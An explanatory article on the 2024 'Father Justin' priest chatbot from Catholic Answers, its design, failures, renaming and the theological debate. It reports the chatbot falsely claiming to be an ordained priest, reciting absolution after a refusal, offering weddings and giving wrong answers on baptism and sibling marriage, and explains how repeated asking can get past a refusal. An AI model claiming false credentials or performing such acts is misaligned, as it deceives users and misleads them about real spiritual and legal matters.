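# Catholic Answers' "Father Justin" chatbot and the debate over AI clergy personas

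## What Catholic Answers launched and why it chose a priest

"Father Justin" was a talking chatbot in the form of a Catholic priest. Catholic Answers, an American organisation run by lay Catholics, put it on its website in April 2024 to answer questions about the faith. Less than two days later, the organisation removed the character's priestly title because users had published exchanges in which it acted as though it could give sacraments. *Only a human being can tell the truth* (2024), a commentary from OSV News, pointed out that other Catholic chatbots, such as Magisterium AI, had drawn very little protest. Those chatbots had no face or Roman collar. The debate that followed was about whether a program may present itself as clergy, and how much of the trouble came from that choice.

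Catholic Answers (2024) dated its launch release Tuesday 23 April, but the Catholic news site The Pillar reported that the announcement came on Monday. National Catholic Register's *Catholic Answers Pulls Plug on ‘Father Justin’ AI Priest* (2024) gives the debut time as "Tuesday at midnight", which may explain the difference.

Catholic Answers exists to do apologetics, the explanation and defence of a religion's teachings by argument. Its founder, the San Diego lawyer Karl Keating, came out of Mass one day in 1979 and found a flyer on every car. It came from a local Fundamentalist church and attacked the Eucharist, the rite in which Catholics believe they receive the body and blood of Christ. Keating wrote a rebuttal, signed it "Catholic Answers" and left it on the windscreens in that church's car park. The group that grew out of this now has staff apologists, a magazine and a radio show.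 It describes itself as an independent nonprofit that takes no money from the Vatican, any diocese or any bishops' conference. The Diocese of San Diego recognises it as an apostolate (a body doing religious work) in good standing, but it is not part of the Church hierarchy, and people listen to it because its apologists know the subject.

A priest's standing comes more from his office than from his learning. Catholics believe that Christ founded the priesthood by calling particular men and entrusting them with its powers, so that a priest performing certain rites acts *in persona Christi*, in the person of Christ. Our Sunday Visitor's *The problem with Catholic Answers’ ‘Father Justin’*, an opinion piece hostile to the chatbot, argued that Catholics do not need their priests to know everything, and that men do not become priests because they did well in the seminary.

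Those powers mostly concern the sacraments, the seven rites (including baptism, confession and marriage) through which Catholics believe God gives grace. In confession, a person tells a priest his or her sins, and the priest forgives them in a set form of words called the absolution. *A Disembodied Gospel*, a priest's article in The Lamp, traces the practice to Christ's words to the apostles that the sins they forgave would be forgiven. Church law accordingly allows only a priest to hear a confession, under canons 965 and 966, which a theologian cites in LMU Newsroom's *Confession to a Computer*.

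Father Justin ran on a large language model, a program trained on text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. Herzfeld, one of the Catholic specialists in Religion News Service's *Silicon Valley bishop, two Catholic AI experts weigh in on AI evangelization* (2024), said such models work from the probability that certain words will follow others. She thought this caused hallucinations, fluent statements that are false or have no basis in the model's sources, and that no amount of testing would eliminate them.

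To make a model play a character, developers write instructions in ordinary language, which the software places before the user's question. The instructions may include a name, an occupation, a manner of speaking, a life story and a list of things to avoid. The model then continues the combined text. If the instructions describe a kindly priest and the user asks about Lent, the most likely continuation is an answer about Lent in a kindly priest's voice. Developers call the resulting character, including its name and appearance, a persona. The underlying model is unchanged, and different instructions would make it play a lawyer instead.

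### Using the app

To use the chatbot, visitors gave Catholic Answers an email address and a mobile number, then waited for an access code. Gina Christian of OSV News noted in *AI ‘priest’ sparks more backlash than belief* (2024) that the same step let users sign up for automated marketing alerts. On the Wednesday after the launch, when about 1,000 people an hour were using the app, the code took minutes to arrive instead of the usual seconds, according to the National Catholic Register.

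The app ran only in a desktop browser, and at launch apparently only in English. Users couldn't type questions. They pressed a microphone button and spoke, and the software transcribed their speech on the screen, often badly. The Register's reporter had to shout into a laptop, and the software transcribed "Eucharist" as "caressed" and "Communion" as "commute". Noor Al-Sibai, in *Catholic Group Defrocks AI Priest After It Gave Strange Answers*, also found that the program often misunderstood spoken questions, including one about Israel and Palestine. This was a poor start for a tool meant to give exact answers about doctrine, because the model could only answer the question as transcribed.

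The text then went to the language model. The Pillar reported that the answers drew on the Catholic Answers library of articles, talks and tracts. *Introducing Virtual Apologist Justin*, Catholic Answers' page for the app after the renaming, adds official church documents to the list. In its launch release, app page and executives' published interviews, the organisation did not name the model or its supplier, or explain how it gave the model the library's material. The missing explanation matters because a model with access to Catholic articles can still draw on everything else in its training.

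An anonymous commenter on a podcast page at The Pillar guessed that the developers had rented a commercial model, searched their own articles for passages close to each question, and sent the model those passages with the question and an instruction to be a priest named Father Justin. That is a common way to build such a tool, but the commenter offered no evidence that Catholic Answers had used it. *Let's chat with Justin, the Catholic apologist AI* (2024), a Freethought Blogs post, describes a test of the renamed version that left the impression of a program picking out keywords and choosing from prewritten answers. The chatbot had repeated and contradicted itself during the test. Catholic Answers said in its release that it was using a language model, and a language model under tight instructions can also repeat and contradict itself.

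A three-dimensional figure spoke the replies. He was a man with a grey beard and bushy eyebrows, dressed in a black cassock and Roman collar, who sat among chirping birds with the Basilica of St Francis of Assisi behind him. He addressed users as "my child" or "my dear friend" and answered in some detail, often quoting Scripture. Catholic Answers named him after St Justin Martyr, a second-century convert and apologist.

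The Lamp's *Electric Priest*, a review based on about two hours with the character, compared the graphics to those of a PlayStation 2, a console from 2000. The reviewer found the speech stunted but admired the pronunciation of church Latin, which chatbots usually mangle. He took the refusal of typed questions as a deliberate attempt to make the character seem human. The chatbot also strained the nearly new gaming laptop used by the blogger at Freethought Blogs, and its voice broke up into echoing gibberish if he opened any other program. Users could download a written transcript at the end of a session.

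### Development and testing

An AI consultant who listened to the Catholic Answers radio show proposed the chatbot, Christian reported in *Catholic Answers ‘no less resolved’ to use AI after ‘Father Justin’ brouhaha* (2024). It became the group's first AI project. Jon Sorensen, the chief operating officer, told The Pillar that most of the cost was existing staff's time, and that the organisation spent about $10,000 beyond that.

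The first character was "Brother Geppetto", a Franciscan friar named after the woodcarver who makes Pinocchio. Sorensen said that the team switched to a parish priest because a friar might seem to favour one school of spirituality over the others, and because parish priests are more common. The designers kept the friar's backdrop, so the parish priest sat in front of the great Franciscan church at Assisi. The setting seems to have influenced his biography too. When The Pillar's interviewer asked, the character claimed that he had been a priest for 25 years and was incardinated (formally attached to a diocese) in Assisi.

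Accounts differ on how long the app took to prepare. Chris Costello, the director of information technology, told Christian that it had taken "four or five months" to develop, while Sorensen spoke of six months of beta-testing with thousands of people. The two figures can hardly both be exact, since the testing was part of the development. Sorensen also said that he had known nothing about AI six months earlier, so his figure may well cover the whole project.

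What the testers asked the app probably matters more than how long they tested it. Costello said that part of the testing involved questions from real radio callers, and that the app's answers differed from those of the programme's hosts but were still accurate. This is a sensible way to test an apologist, but people who call an apologetics programme want to know what the Church teaches and why, and don't ask the host to forgive their sins. Their questions would show whether the app could explain doctrine accurately, but almost nothing about what people say to a priest. Christopher Check, the organisation's president, conceded in his statement on the renaming, *Just “Justin” for Now* (Check, 2024), that the team "didn't anticipate" that anyone might seek absolution from a computer graphic.

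Gloria Purvis, a Catholic author and podcaster who has worked in computer programming, was harsher. She told Christian that the developers had skipped basic testing and had not listed the situations the app would have to handle, such as a user asking for absolution. Sorensen defended the team by saying that developers can test for a year and still miss things, because somebody will always use the program in a way they didn't expect. That is true of language models in general, but it is a weak excuse here because hearing confessions is one of the first things anyone associates with a priest.

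### Why a chatbot, and why a priest

Sorensen gave two reasons for the project. AI was not going away, so his staff should learn how it worked, and people were sending in more questions than the staff could answer. The radio show takes about eight questions a day, while the website has more than two million visits a month. He described mountains of emails, and many visitors never used the site's search engine. Several years earlier the organisation had closed a question-and-answer feature on its website because thousands of queries swamped its apologists. According to Catholic Answers, even five times the staff working around the clock could not keep up, and people were turning to AI for answers anyway. Donna Barrack, the marketing director, gave another reason, telling the National Catholic Register that the app was a way of "gamifying" questions and answers to appeal to the young.

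The Pillar's interviewer objected that teaching the faith takes place between people, and that callers to the radio show at least speak to a person. Sorensen replied that most of the organisation's audience already encountered it through web searches and videos, without speaking to anyone. He said he would have preferred personal contact in every case but did not have the people or money for it.

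All this supports building a chatbot, but the chatbot didn't have to be a priest. Sorensen said that the organisation was not committed to the character, that changing it would take a couple of days, and that a plain chatbot with no avatar would still be a good way to get answers.

In the launch release, Costello said the team had deliberately chosen a parish priest to convey the spirit of the answers, "authoritative yet approachable", and to honour real priests. Check wrote that the character was meant "to convey a quality of knowledge and authority" and to show respect for the clergy. Sorensen wanted a figure people would recognise as Catholic.

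He also gave The Pillar a technical reason for the character's backstory, which was that a detailed character helps to create guardrails, or limits that keep a model from straying. This fits the way these models work. Detailed instructions describing one consistent person make fewer continuations likely, so a model playing a devout parish priest is less apt to tell dirty jokes or argue for atheism. It is unclear how much of the biography the team had written. Sorensen said "Probably a lot", so the model may have made up the rest.

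But a priest's backstory makes priestly behaviour of every kind more likely. In the books, films and articles a model learns from, priests explain doctrine, but they also hear confessions, absolve and marry people. Instructions that make the model more likely to explain doctrine also make it more likely to offer absolution, unless the developers separately forbid this and the model follows the rule even when users push it. The persona was a reasonable way to guard against heresy, but it made the chatbot more likely to make the mistake of acting as a priest than if it had no persona.

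Sorensen said the team had put disclaimers all over the app, and Costello stressed in the release that it was no substitute for a priest, a teacher or a spiritual adviser. Costello also said he was "confident that our users will not mistake the AI for a human being". He was probably right on that narrow point, since few adults would mistake a cartoon accompanied by birdsong for a living man. Check later told Christian that anybody looking at it could see it was not a real priest.

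That confidence is in tension with the reason for choosing a priest. A collar lends authority to an answer only if the user responds to the character at least a little as people respond to a priest. Catholic Answers wanted users to give the answers more trust and attention, and assumed that this response would stop short of anything sacramental. An actor in a cassock can rely on the same assumption because the audience knows it is watching a performance. A user alone at a computer, talking aloud to a figure who says "my child", has fewer such cues, so the disclaimers had to make clear that he was not a real priest. Catholic Answers' later account, *Artificial Intelligence Justin*, gives "to avoid confusion" as one purpose of the renaming.

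## What the chatbot said and how it lost the priest's title

The character claimed to be a priest, despite disclaimers around the app stating that it was not. When Al-Sibai tested it for the technology site Futurism, it claimed to be a real priest who lived in Assisi and had felt "a strong calling to the priesthood" from a young age. It gave The Pillar much the same life story. Christian, reporting for OSV News, quoted an X post by Katie Conrad, a professor of English at the University of Kansas, who wrote that she had got the character to claim ordination by "an actual living human bishop".

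The chatbot's line "I am as real as the faith we share", which Futurism printed under its headline, is weaker evidence because it was a reply to the misheard question about Israel and Palestine. The software may have transcribed "Israel" as "is real". The evidence that the chatbot claimed to be a priest doesn't depend on that reply.

### Confession and absolution

Conrad also reported that the chatbot would hear her confession and absolve her. According to Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet culture, she posted a transcript in which it offered her the sacrament after an earlier refusal. *The rise and fall of the AI 'Father Justin'*, a commentary on the affair, quotes one such confession without naming the penitent, who was probably Conrad. In its account, the penitent opened with the traditional "Bless me father, for I have sinned" and confessed to anger about AI chatbots in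 inappropriate places. The chatbot offered biblical advice on anger, set a penance of three Our Fathers, and then recited the absolution, beginning "I absolve you of your sins". The Pillar's interviewer also received a penance and absolution just by asking "Father Justin" to hear a confession.

Under canon 959 of the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law*, the Church's collection of numbered laws, forgiveness in confession comes through absolution by a "legitimate minister". That minister must be a priest. In addition to ordination, canon 966 in IntraText's online copy of the *Code of Canon Law* requires the priest to have the "faculty", or official permission, to absolve the people who confess to him. The chatbot had neither, so its words could not absolve anyone.

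Canon 960 makes individual confession and absolution the only ordinary way for a Catholic conscious of grave sin to be reconciled with God and the Church. The danger was that a user who believed the chatbot could absolve sins might put off seeing a real priest. There is no sign that anyone did. The penitents in the published cases were a critic of chatbots and a reporter, both of whom were testing Father Justin.

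Church law treats a false absolution as a crime. Under canon 1379 of the Code of Canon Law, a person who cannot validly give absolution but tries to, or who hears a sacramental confession anyway, automatically incurs an interdict, which bars them from the sacraments. Anyone who pretends to administer another sacrament faces "a just penalty". But canon 1311 applies these penalties to "Christ's faithful who commit offences", and a program is not one of the faithful. The people who built the chatbot could be among the faithful, but nothing suggests that they meant it to hear confessions.

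Canon 1386 also punishes anyone who uses a technical device to record a confession, "either real or simulated", or who publishes one. The app produced transcripts, and users posted their exchanges on X. But the canon covers the words of a priest or a penitent, and its drafters presumably had hidden recorders in mind, so it probably does not apply to a test conversation with software.

### Baptism with Gatorade

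The Pillar asked the chatbot whether a parent could baptise a baby with Gatorade, an American sports drink, in an emergency. The chatbot wrongly answered yes. Church law relaxes the rules of baptism in an emergency, but it does not allow baptism with Gatorade.

Ordinarily a bishop, priest or deacon baptises a baby in a church, with blessed water, following the approved rite and with the consent of at least one parent. If the baby is in danger of death, canon law lifts nearly all of these requirements. Any person with the right intention may baptise (canon 861), the water need not be blessed (canon 853), the baptism may take place in a private house (canon 860), and it is lawful even if the parents object (canon 868). The *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the Vatican's official summary of doctrine, allows even an unbaptised person to baptise in such an emergency.

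Even in urgent necessity, canon 850 requires whatever the sacrament needs to be valid. For baptism, canon 849 requires "a washing of true water with the proper form of words". An emergency can change who baptises and where, but the washing must still be with water. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* from the American bishops' conference (USCCB) allows anyone to baptise in case of necessity, provided that he pours water and says the words.

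Faith magazine's *What is necessary for a valid baptism?* explains that the valid matter for baptism, the physical substance the sacrament needs, is what people commonly regard as water. Tap water and salt water qualify despite the substances dissolved in them, while beer, saliva and tears do not. By that test Gatorade fails too, because people don't regard it as water even though it is mostly water.

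The chatbot may have confused the rule on who can baptise in an emergency with the rule on what liquid can be used. Catholic writing on emergency baptism dwells on how much the Church permits, and a model that had learned this pattern could easily have extended the leniency about the person to the liquid. This is an inference, and the question may instead have been misheard. Under canon 842, an unbaptised person cannot validly receive any other sacrament, so if a family acted on the chatbot's answer and the child survived, the child could grow up taking part in rites that had no effect.

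### Weddings and a brother

Conrad's post said the chatbot would "marry" her as well, meaning conduct her wedding. PC Gamer's *Catholic 'media ministry' defrocks AWOL AI priest* (2024) describes posted logs, possibly hers, that contain the same offer. In the Western Church the bride and groom give each other the sacrament, and a priest or deacon normally receives their promises as the Church's official witness, a role a program cannot hold.

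Accounts of the chatbot's most notorious answer about marriage differ. Know Your Meme credits Conrad with screenshots in which it told her how to go about marrying her brother and objected only at the third attempt. The Lamp says it "tacitly approved" of a user's wish to do so, while PC Gamer describes advice on preparing for the wedding. These accounts are compatible if the chatbot gave ordinary wedding advice and overlooked the word "brother". Missing the problem in this way would be a different fault from teaching that siblings may marry, but still a bad one in a tool for explaining Catholic doctrine.

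Canon 1091, in IntraText's copy of the code, makes marriage between relatives in the collateral line (people who share an ancestor without descending from each other) invalid up to the fourth degree. The degree is the number of steps from one relative up to the shared ancestor and down to the other. A bishop can grant an exception, called a dispensation, to first cousins, who are four steps apart. Under canon 1078, the Church never grants one to siblings, who are two steps apart.

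### Why the answers contradicted each other

On Wednesday 24 April, the day after the launch release, Christian reported several incompatible answers from the chatbot. Asked whether it could forgive sins, it replied that as a Catholic priest it had the authority to administer confession, a power passed down from the Apostles to all ordained priests. But when asked directly whether it could hear a confession and give absolution, it said it could not do so "through this medium" because the sacrament required a personal encounter. It recommended a local church, but added that "as an AI" it could not put anyone in touch with one. When asked about hate mail, it answered as both an AI and a priest, saying that as an AI it received no mail, then quoting Christ's blessing on those who suffer insults for his sake.

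A person who gave these answers would be lying or confused, but a language model can give them without a settled view of what it is. Although Catholic Answers has not published the chatbot's instructions, the replies seem to reflect at least two. The known one told the model to be Father Justin, and the refusals suggest that another told it not to administer sacraments. A question about forgiving sins mainly involves the first instruction, so the chatbot answers as a priest. A question about hearing a confession and giving absolution is closer to what the second forbids, so both affect the reply. The phrase "through this medium" satisfies both because it presents the speaker as a priest who can't absolve online. The words "as an AI" may come from the underlying model, because developers commonly train models to describe themselves that way.

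Such a refusal still leaves the priest persona in place. The model bases each reply on the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, so once it has said that a bishop ordained it, its next reply is more likely to fit that claim. A user can also start confessing without asking the question first. "Bless me father, for I have sinned" opens a rite with a familiar sequence, and the model will tend to continue the sequence through to the absolution.

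A user may also get past a refusal by repeating the request, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a refusal failed once in 20 tries on average, and each try was independent. A user who tried 20 times would have about a 64 per cent chance of receiving at least one absolution. These figures are invented, but they show why a rule that seems reliable when a tester asks once may fail when a user keeps asking.

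Persistence doesn't quite explain The Pillar's experience, since its interviewer apparently just asked. Catholic Answers may have tightened the rule between that conversation and Christian's. Sorensen told The Pillar on the Tuesday that his team would be fixing holes over the next couple of days. But the chatbot seems to have refused Conrad before giving her absolution, which suggests that the rule already existed and did not always work.

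### How often it went wrong

No one has published an error rate for the chatbot. The known failures are exchanges that users and reporters chose to publish because they were wrong or funny, and few people would have posted a sound explanation of Lent. About 1,000 people an hour were using the app on the Wednesday, so even if only one in 200 conversations had gone wrong, there would have been about five failures an hour, more than enough for a scandal on X.

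The best evidence in the chatbot's favour comes from Timothy Nerozzi's two-hour test, published in The Lamp. Nerozzi tried to make the chatbot slip, first by seeking sympathy for sedevacantism, the belief that there is currently no legitimate pope. It flatly rebuked him. He then asked about papal heresy, the Second Vatican Council, abortion, blessings for homosexual couples, Freemasons, the supposed murder of Pope John Paul I, and whether his grandmother was in heaven. After dozens of such questions, he had received no answer about which he could "reasonably complain". Catholic News Agency's *Catholic Answers pulls plug on AI priest ‘Father Justin’* (2024) likewise reported short, substantive answers whenever the software understood the question. When asked why Catholics should go to church on Sunday, the chatbot quoted a psalm, St Paul and the Gospel of John.

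Nerozzi's result deserves more weight than any single screenshot because he reported all his questions, including those the chatbot answered well but unremarkably. It is still one man's judgement, and he may have been generous. When pressed for an analogy for the Trinity, the chatbot said that all analogies fall short, then offered water, ice and steam. Theologians often criticise that comparison because it suggests one person in three successive forms, an idea the Church condemned as heresy long ago.

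In ordinary conversation during his test, the chatbot told him clearly that it could not forgive sins or confer sacraments, and he thought he had failed to get an absolution because he hadn't pressed hard enough. Church Times' *Avatar priest ‘unfrocked’ after online blunders* (2024) reported complaints that the avatar was heretical, but the published exchanges do little to support them. The chatbot did rather well on contested doctrine, where one might have expected its worst answers. Its answers about Gatorade and the brother were mistakes about Church law, and in the confessions it performed acts that only a priest may perform.

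Check told Christian that some users had been "deliberately trying to trick it", and that the logs showed one person who finally got the chatbot to err had a substantial background in AI. His explanation is partly fair, since Nerozzi admits he was trying to trap the chatbot. But it doesn't apply to The Pillar's interviewer, who needed no special skill to ask for confession.

### From "Father Justin" to "Justin"

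The launch post on X had 1.2 million views in Know Your Meme's copy, but only a little over 270 likes in a week. On 23 April, Sorensen told The Pillar that he would probably change the character, although he did not necessarily share the objections to it. Shortly after the interview appeared, the organisation confirmed that it would drop the priest.

By about 5 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday, the character had gone silent. The microphone button no longer worked, and the character was, in Christian's description, "staring wistfully off-camera". Check's statement was on X by about the same time. A few hours later the character returned as "Justin", wearing a button-down shirt.

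In the statement, Check promised a new lay character "within a week or so" and said the old one would be called just "Justin" until then. He refused to call this laicization, the removal of a priest from the clerical state, because the character "never was a real priest". Headline writers still used "laicized", "defrocked" and "unfrocked" as a joke. The wording matters to Catholics because only someone validly ordained can be laicized.

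The statement contains no apology, although Know Your Meme reported that Catholic Answers apologised. Check wrote that he and his colleagues had received "a good deal of helpful feedback" and that they heard people's concerns. He gave the priestly character as the reason for the change and said nothing about Gatorade or marriage. He acknowledged that someone might seek absolution from the app but did not say that it had given any. He later told Christian that the affair was "at best a misstep or failure to read the room" and complained of "pearl-clutching". Catholic Answers later went further and conceded that some responses implied the chatbot could administer absolution and matrimony, which is still a mild description given that the chatbot had recited the absolution.

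The first replacement title was "lay theologian". When Al-Sibai questioned the chatbot again, it denied ever having been a priest, deacon or bishop. Despite the new title and clothes, it still presented itself as both a person and a machine, saying first that it had dedicated its life to studying the faith and then that it was "an AI, not a real man".

By 29 April the chatbot's title was "virtual apologist". Deseret News (2024) described Justin as wearing a blazer and an open-necked shirt, and reported a notice that he was "for educational and entertainment purposes only" and no replacement for human interaction. He had the same face and beard, so the promised new character seems to have been the old one with a change of clothes.

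Some of the answers had improved. When PC Gamer's reporter repeated the notorious questions, Justin sent him to a real priest for confession, rejected marriage between siblings and ruled out baptism with Gatorade. Nerozzi got Justin to agree that a lay person can baptise, pointed out that Justin was now a lay person, and asked for baptism. The chatbot replied that it was a virtual assistant, not a real man. These tests covered only a few questions, the ones whose answers Catholic Answers had most reason to fix.

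The chatbot's title, clothes, description of itself and at least some of its answers changed. Catholic Answers has not said whether it also changed the language model or the material behind the answers.

Justin then dropped out of the news. The Lamp had Nerozzi on its podcast to "interview" the newly lay chatbot, and Catholic Answers added Spanish. Catholic Answers is not known to have announced the app's closure. In December 2025 it was still offering access codes on the app's page, although that does not prove that the app still worked. It was also still promising a mobile version "soon", as it had in the launch announcement in April 2024.

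## Arguments for and against a chatbot that presents as clergy

By the time Catholic Answers stopped presenting the chatbot as a priest, hardly anyone was defending a priest character that recited absolution. People still disagreed about what was wrong with it, partly because they were arguing about three different questions: whether software can minister to anyone, whether it may look like a minister, and whether it should teach the faith at all. Catholic Answers agreed with its critics that software cannot minister, but thought it was acceptable for the chatbot to look like a priest and that it ought to teach. Father Patrick Briscoe, a Dominican friar who edits Our Sunday Visitor, objected mainly to the priestly appearance. The writer Leah Libresco Sargeant also objected to the chatbot teaching the faith, even if it did not look like a priest.

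### Whether software can minister

Oscar Cantú, the bishop of San Jose, whose diocese includes Silicon Valley, told Religion News Service that reciting the formula of absolution did not make it a sacrament. He said a robot in the guise of a priest could confuse people about the need to celebrate the sacraments in person. He is right under canon law, and Catholic Answers never claimed otherwise. But that doesn't explain why the Church reserves confession to priests. If the only reason were that priests are wiser or more patient than machines, it would no longer hold once a machine was good enough.

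In a thought experiment in The Lamp, Father Jim Morin, who teaches at a seminary in Nebraska, imagined a chatbot confessor that is always attentive and patient. It fits its advice to each penitent's age, language and state of life, draws only on the best Catholic moral theology, and applies canon law correctly. The Vatican's doctrinal office has approved it, and the local bishop decides where and when people may use it.

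Morin lists the usual reasons for confessing to a priest. Saying one's sins aloud to another person sharpens self-examination, and hearing words of mercy helps the penitent experience forgiveness. The priest is also trained to judge repentance and resolve doubts, and he reconciles the penitent with the Church as well as with God. The imaginary chatbot would match a priest's training and might provide some of the psychological benefits. But Morin thinks every well-taught Catholic knows that it could not replace a priest's absolution, so he looks for a deeper reason.

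He answers that Christians hope for the resurrection of the body and that Christ saved them by offering his own body on the cross. In the sacraments, people share in that offering through words spoken with human breath and through water, oil, bread and wine. In his view, a chatbot has no body to offer for anyone, and making it more accurate or more patient would not change this.

For someone who accepts these premises, the objection holds even if the chatbot performs perfectly. Morin's appeal to love is weaker than his appeal to the body. He writes that a priest who gives rambling advice and a quick absolution with love gives infinitely more than a chatbot. But Catholics believe that a cold, bored priest absolves validly, because a sacrament doesn't depend on the holiness of the man who performs it. The difference between his absolution and a chatbot's must therefore lie in his ordination,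 and Morin's argument about the body helps explain why the Church ordains human beings.

Morin also excludes AI from homilies and even from the parish bulletin. He says a priest who preaches a generated homily is delivering something he does not possess. Priests have always borrowed from commentaries and other people's sermons, but Morin replies that they still have to digest the material and produce the homily themselves. Cantú would let a priest pressed for time start from ChatGPT's suggestions, provided that he makes the homily his own. Cantú's rule seems better, because a priest can digest a chatbot's suggestions just as he digests a commentary. Morin allows that this might be possible but doubts that it would work in practice.

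### Whether it may look like a minister

Briscoe argued in Our Sunday Visitor that Catholic Answers wanted its program to have authority and so "seized the image of authority that belongs only to holy orders", the sacrament by which the Church ordains its clergy. Learning does not make a man a priest, he reasoned, so good answers could not entitle a program to be presented as one. He added that seminaries have focused on the human formation of future priests for 30 years, and that the Church has been working to keep automatons out of holy orders.

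Briscoe's argument would apply even if the chatbot had made no mistakes. A Father Justin that never absolved anyone and always insisted on water for baptism would still have drawn on the trust that people give to priests because of their ordination. Check said he wanted to convey authority, which supports the factual part of Briscoe's argument.

Noreen Herzfeld, a professor of theology and computer science, told Religion News Service that the character had been "impersonating a priest", which Catholicism treats as a very serious sin. This is a fair description of what the character did, but it probably goes too far as a charge against the developers. Impersonation usually involves an intention to deceive, and their disclaimers are evidence against that.

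Check defended the chatbot in an interview with the Jesuit magazine America by saying, "Obviously, it's not a real person". Sorensen had already described the idea to The Pillar as "cartoonish". They were right about the graphics, but the character said aloud that it was a real priest, which makes a disclaimer less effective.

Conrad, the English professor who had received absolution from the chatbot, gave another answer to Check in America magazine. She said people project human qualities onto computer systems that mirror their behaviour, and treat them differently "even when we know better".

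The experience of Delaney Coyne, who wrote the America article, fits this. Coyne had struggled with confession since a bad experience as a teenager and had prayed for months for the strength to return. Although the chatbot had already explained that, as an AI, it had no physical location, Coyne lied to it, saying the last confession was a month ago, because the truth was too shameful to say aloud "even to a computer". When the chatbot recited the absolution, Coyne's stomach turned. One journalist's reaction is thin evidence, but Coyne plainly knew that the priest was software and responded to it as a priest anyway. Coyne also resembled, more than the other testers did, the users critics worried about, who wanted absolution but were afraid to ask a priest for it.

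Changing the character's clothes did not satisfy everyone. Cantú objected even to the title "lay theologian", because theology begins with faith, and knowing Scripture and church teaching is not enough. James Keenan, a Jesuit moral theologian at Boston College, said in the magazine America that a catechist gives people the foundations, while a theologian keeps interpreting the tradition as new situations arise. In end-of-life care, for example, the Church clearly forbids direct killing and assisted suicide, but people caring for the dying still face decisions that those rules do not settle. Coyne concluded that the chatbot could manage limited catechesis but not theology. The later title, "virtual apologist", avoids most of this difficulty, and the word "virtual" partly meets Cantú's other demand, that chatbots make very clear that they are AI.

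Sargeant objected to any human character, arguing in First Things' *The Defrocking of Father AI* that a chatbot which offers to pray for its new "friend" cannot keep the promise. The lay Justin no longer claimed to be ordained but still claimed a spiritual life. It suggested to Coyne that they pray together, quoting Christ's promise to be present where two or three gather, and admitted only under pressure that it could not pray as humans do. Erlandson (2024), in *Father Justin explains it all for you*, attributed the character to a wider habit of giving machines an "ersatz human warmth", and complained that even his Subaru tells him "see you" when he turns off the engine.

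### Whether better testing would have helped

Gloria Purvis faulted the developers for not listing the situations the app would face, and told Christian that they had not worked out rules for handling them either. She wondered whether the character would try to consecrate the Eucharist if a user said he had some bread. On X, Conrad advised people not to launch chatbots without understanding how they work.

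Check's explanations are hard to reconcile. In his statement on the renaming, he said the team had not anticipated anyone seeking absolution, but he told the magazine America, "We thought we had accommodated the sacramental question". If the remark to America is accurate, Purvis was wrong that the team had overlooked the problem but still right about the testing, because the safeguard failed within a day.

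Techdirt's *Catholic AI Priest Stripped Of Priesthood After Some Unfortunate Interactions* put more of the blame on the technology. The article argued that a chatbot given a logical prompt will answer logically unless guardrails prevent certain answers, and that launching one without embarrassment is "really hard". It recommended keeping to narrow, well-tested uses. After its reporter heard the character claim to be a priest, Futurism asked Catholic Answers and the Vatican's technology office whether the character counted as one, but neither replied.

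Purvis and Techdirt can both be right, since it is much easier to foresee a request for absolution than to make a language model refuse it every time. A team that understood both points would have had a good reason not to launch Justin as a priest. Check told America magazine that making Justin a layman "just solved that problem".

### Whether a chatbot should teach the faith

Sargeant's main argument was that teaching by chatbot demeans the person asking, even when the information is correct. She wrote that someone who approaches the Church with a question is always asking both what the Church says about the topic and whether Jesus loves them. In her view, another person usually answers the second question without words, by giving time and attention, which a chatbot can only imitate.

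Sorensen argued that little of his organisation's contact with people was personal to begin with. He told The Pillar that a speaker reaches a few thousand people at most, while a video by one of its apologists may get 50,000 views soon after it appears. Such material can matter a great deal to the people who find it. Catholic News Service's *Catholic chat bot* quotes Father Michael Baggot, who took his questions to the internet before he became a Catholic and remembers how important those resources were to him.

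Sargeant did not object to reference material. But unlike an article, Father Justin called users "my dear friend" and offered to pray. Sorensen's comparison therefore works well for a plain chatbot that finds and summarises articles, but poorly for one presented as a bearded man who seems to be listening.

They also disagreed about people who are too shy to ask a priest. When a friend suggested to Sargeant that some questions are too personal or embarrassing to ask a priest, she answered that Catholic Answers' existing articles serve such people better than a false friendship. Russell Moore, the editor in chief of the Protestant magazine Christianity Today, was less sure. An AI expert had told him that people admit things to a machine that they hide from other people, and that a heavy drinker, for instance, is more honest with a chatbot than with his doctor about how much he drinks. The expert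 expected people to be just as open with questions about guilt and death. Moore compared such users to Nicodemus, who came to Jesus at night.

Herzfeld took the same fact as a warning. She said she had been a shy child and would never have gone to her pastor or her parents if she'd had a chatbot to ask. Which of them is right depends on what the shy person would have done without the chatbot. A child with a kind pastor nearby loses the chance to talk to him, but an adult who would have asked nobody may benefit. Nobody in the 2024 debate had figures on how many users were in either position.

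Moore warned his readers not to laugh at Catholic Answers too soon. He recalled the evangelist D. L. Moody, who told a critic that he preferred his own way of evangelizing to the critic's way of not evangelizing. But Moore was still uneasy, and wrote that even a tract found in the street has a human being behind it. He was only "almost persuaded" that a chatbot is a tool like the quill St Paul used.

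Herzfeld also feared a spiritual "de-skilling", in which young people come to think that religion is just about answers. An essay in the online journal Public Discourse develops the idea through prudence, the virtue of applying general principles to particular cases. People acquire prudence by making decisions, much as they learn basketball by shooting the ball, so handing moral questions to a chatbot deprives them of practice. The essay maintains that this objection would hold even if the chatbot never made a mistake. The objection is plausible when someone asks whether to leave a marriage, but it has little force when someone asks when Lent begins.

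A related worry was that people would believe the software too readily. Conrad told America about automation bias, the tendency to trust an answer more because it came from an automated system. Keenan said that behind the answers "the authority is always human authority". In this case that authority was largely the Catholic Answers website, and Coyne pointed out that the chatbot's account of the tradition deserved no more deference than any article there. A writer on transubstantiation, the doctrine that bread and wine become Christ's body and blood, gave an example in Our Sunday Visitor. A man who was misrepresenting the doctrine demanded citations from the writer, received them, and then announced that an AI had agreed with his own view, as though that settled the matter.

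Several Catholics accepted chatbots as research tools as long as people checked the results. Father Thomas Dailey, who teaches preaching at a seminary in Pennsylvania, had not tried the app, but he told Christian that language models could supply "a wealth of information at a moment's notice", which people would still have to verify and decide how to apply. Nerozzi, after two hours of trying to trip up the character, called it "an incredible reference tool" in The Lamp and hoped that the technology would help to train real priests. A tool that needs checking suits seminarians, who know enough to notice a bad answer, better than it suits Sorensen's audience, many of whom were asking because they didn't know.

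### How accurate AI answers on faith are now

How much users need to check the answers depends on how often they are wrong. In 2024 Sargeant wrote that nobody could reliably train a chatbot to speak the truth, and Herzfeld said that such systems would "always get off track". Those judgements were reasonable for the models of the time. Research from 2026 gives a better picture, although most of it uses language models to grade other language models.

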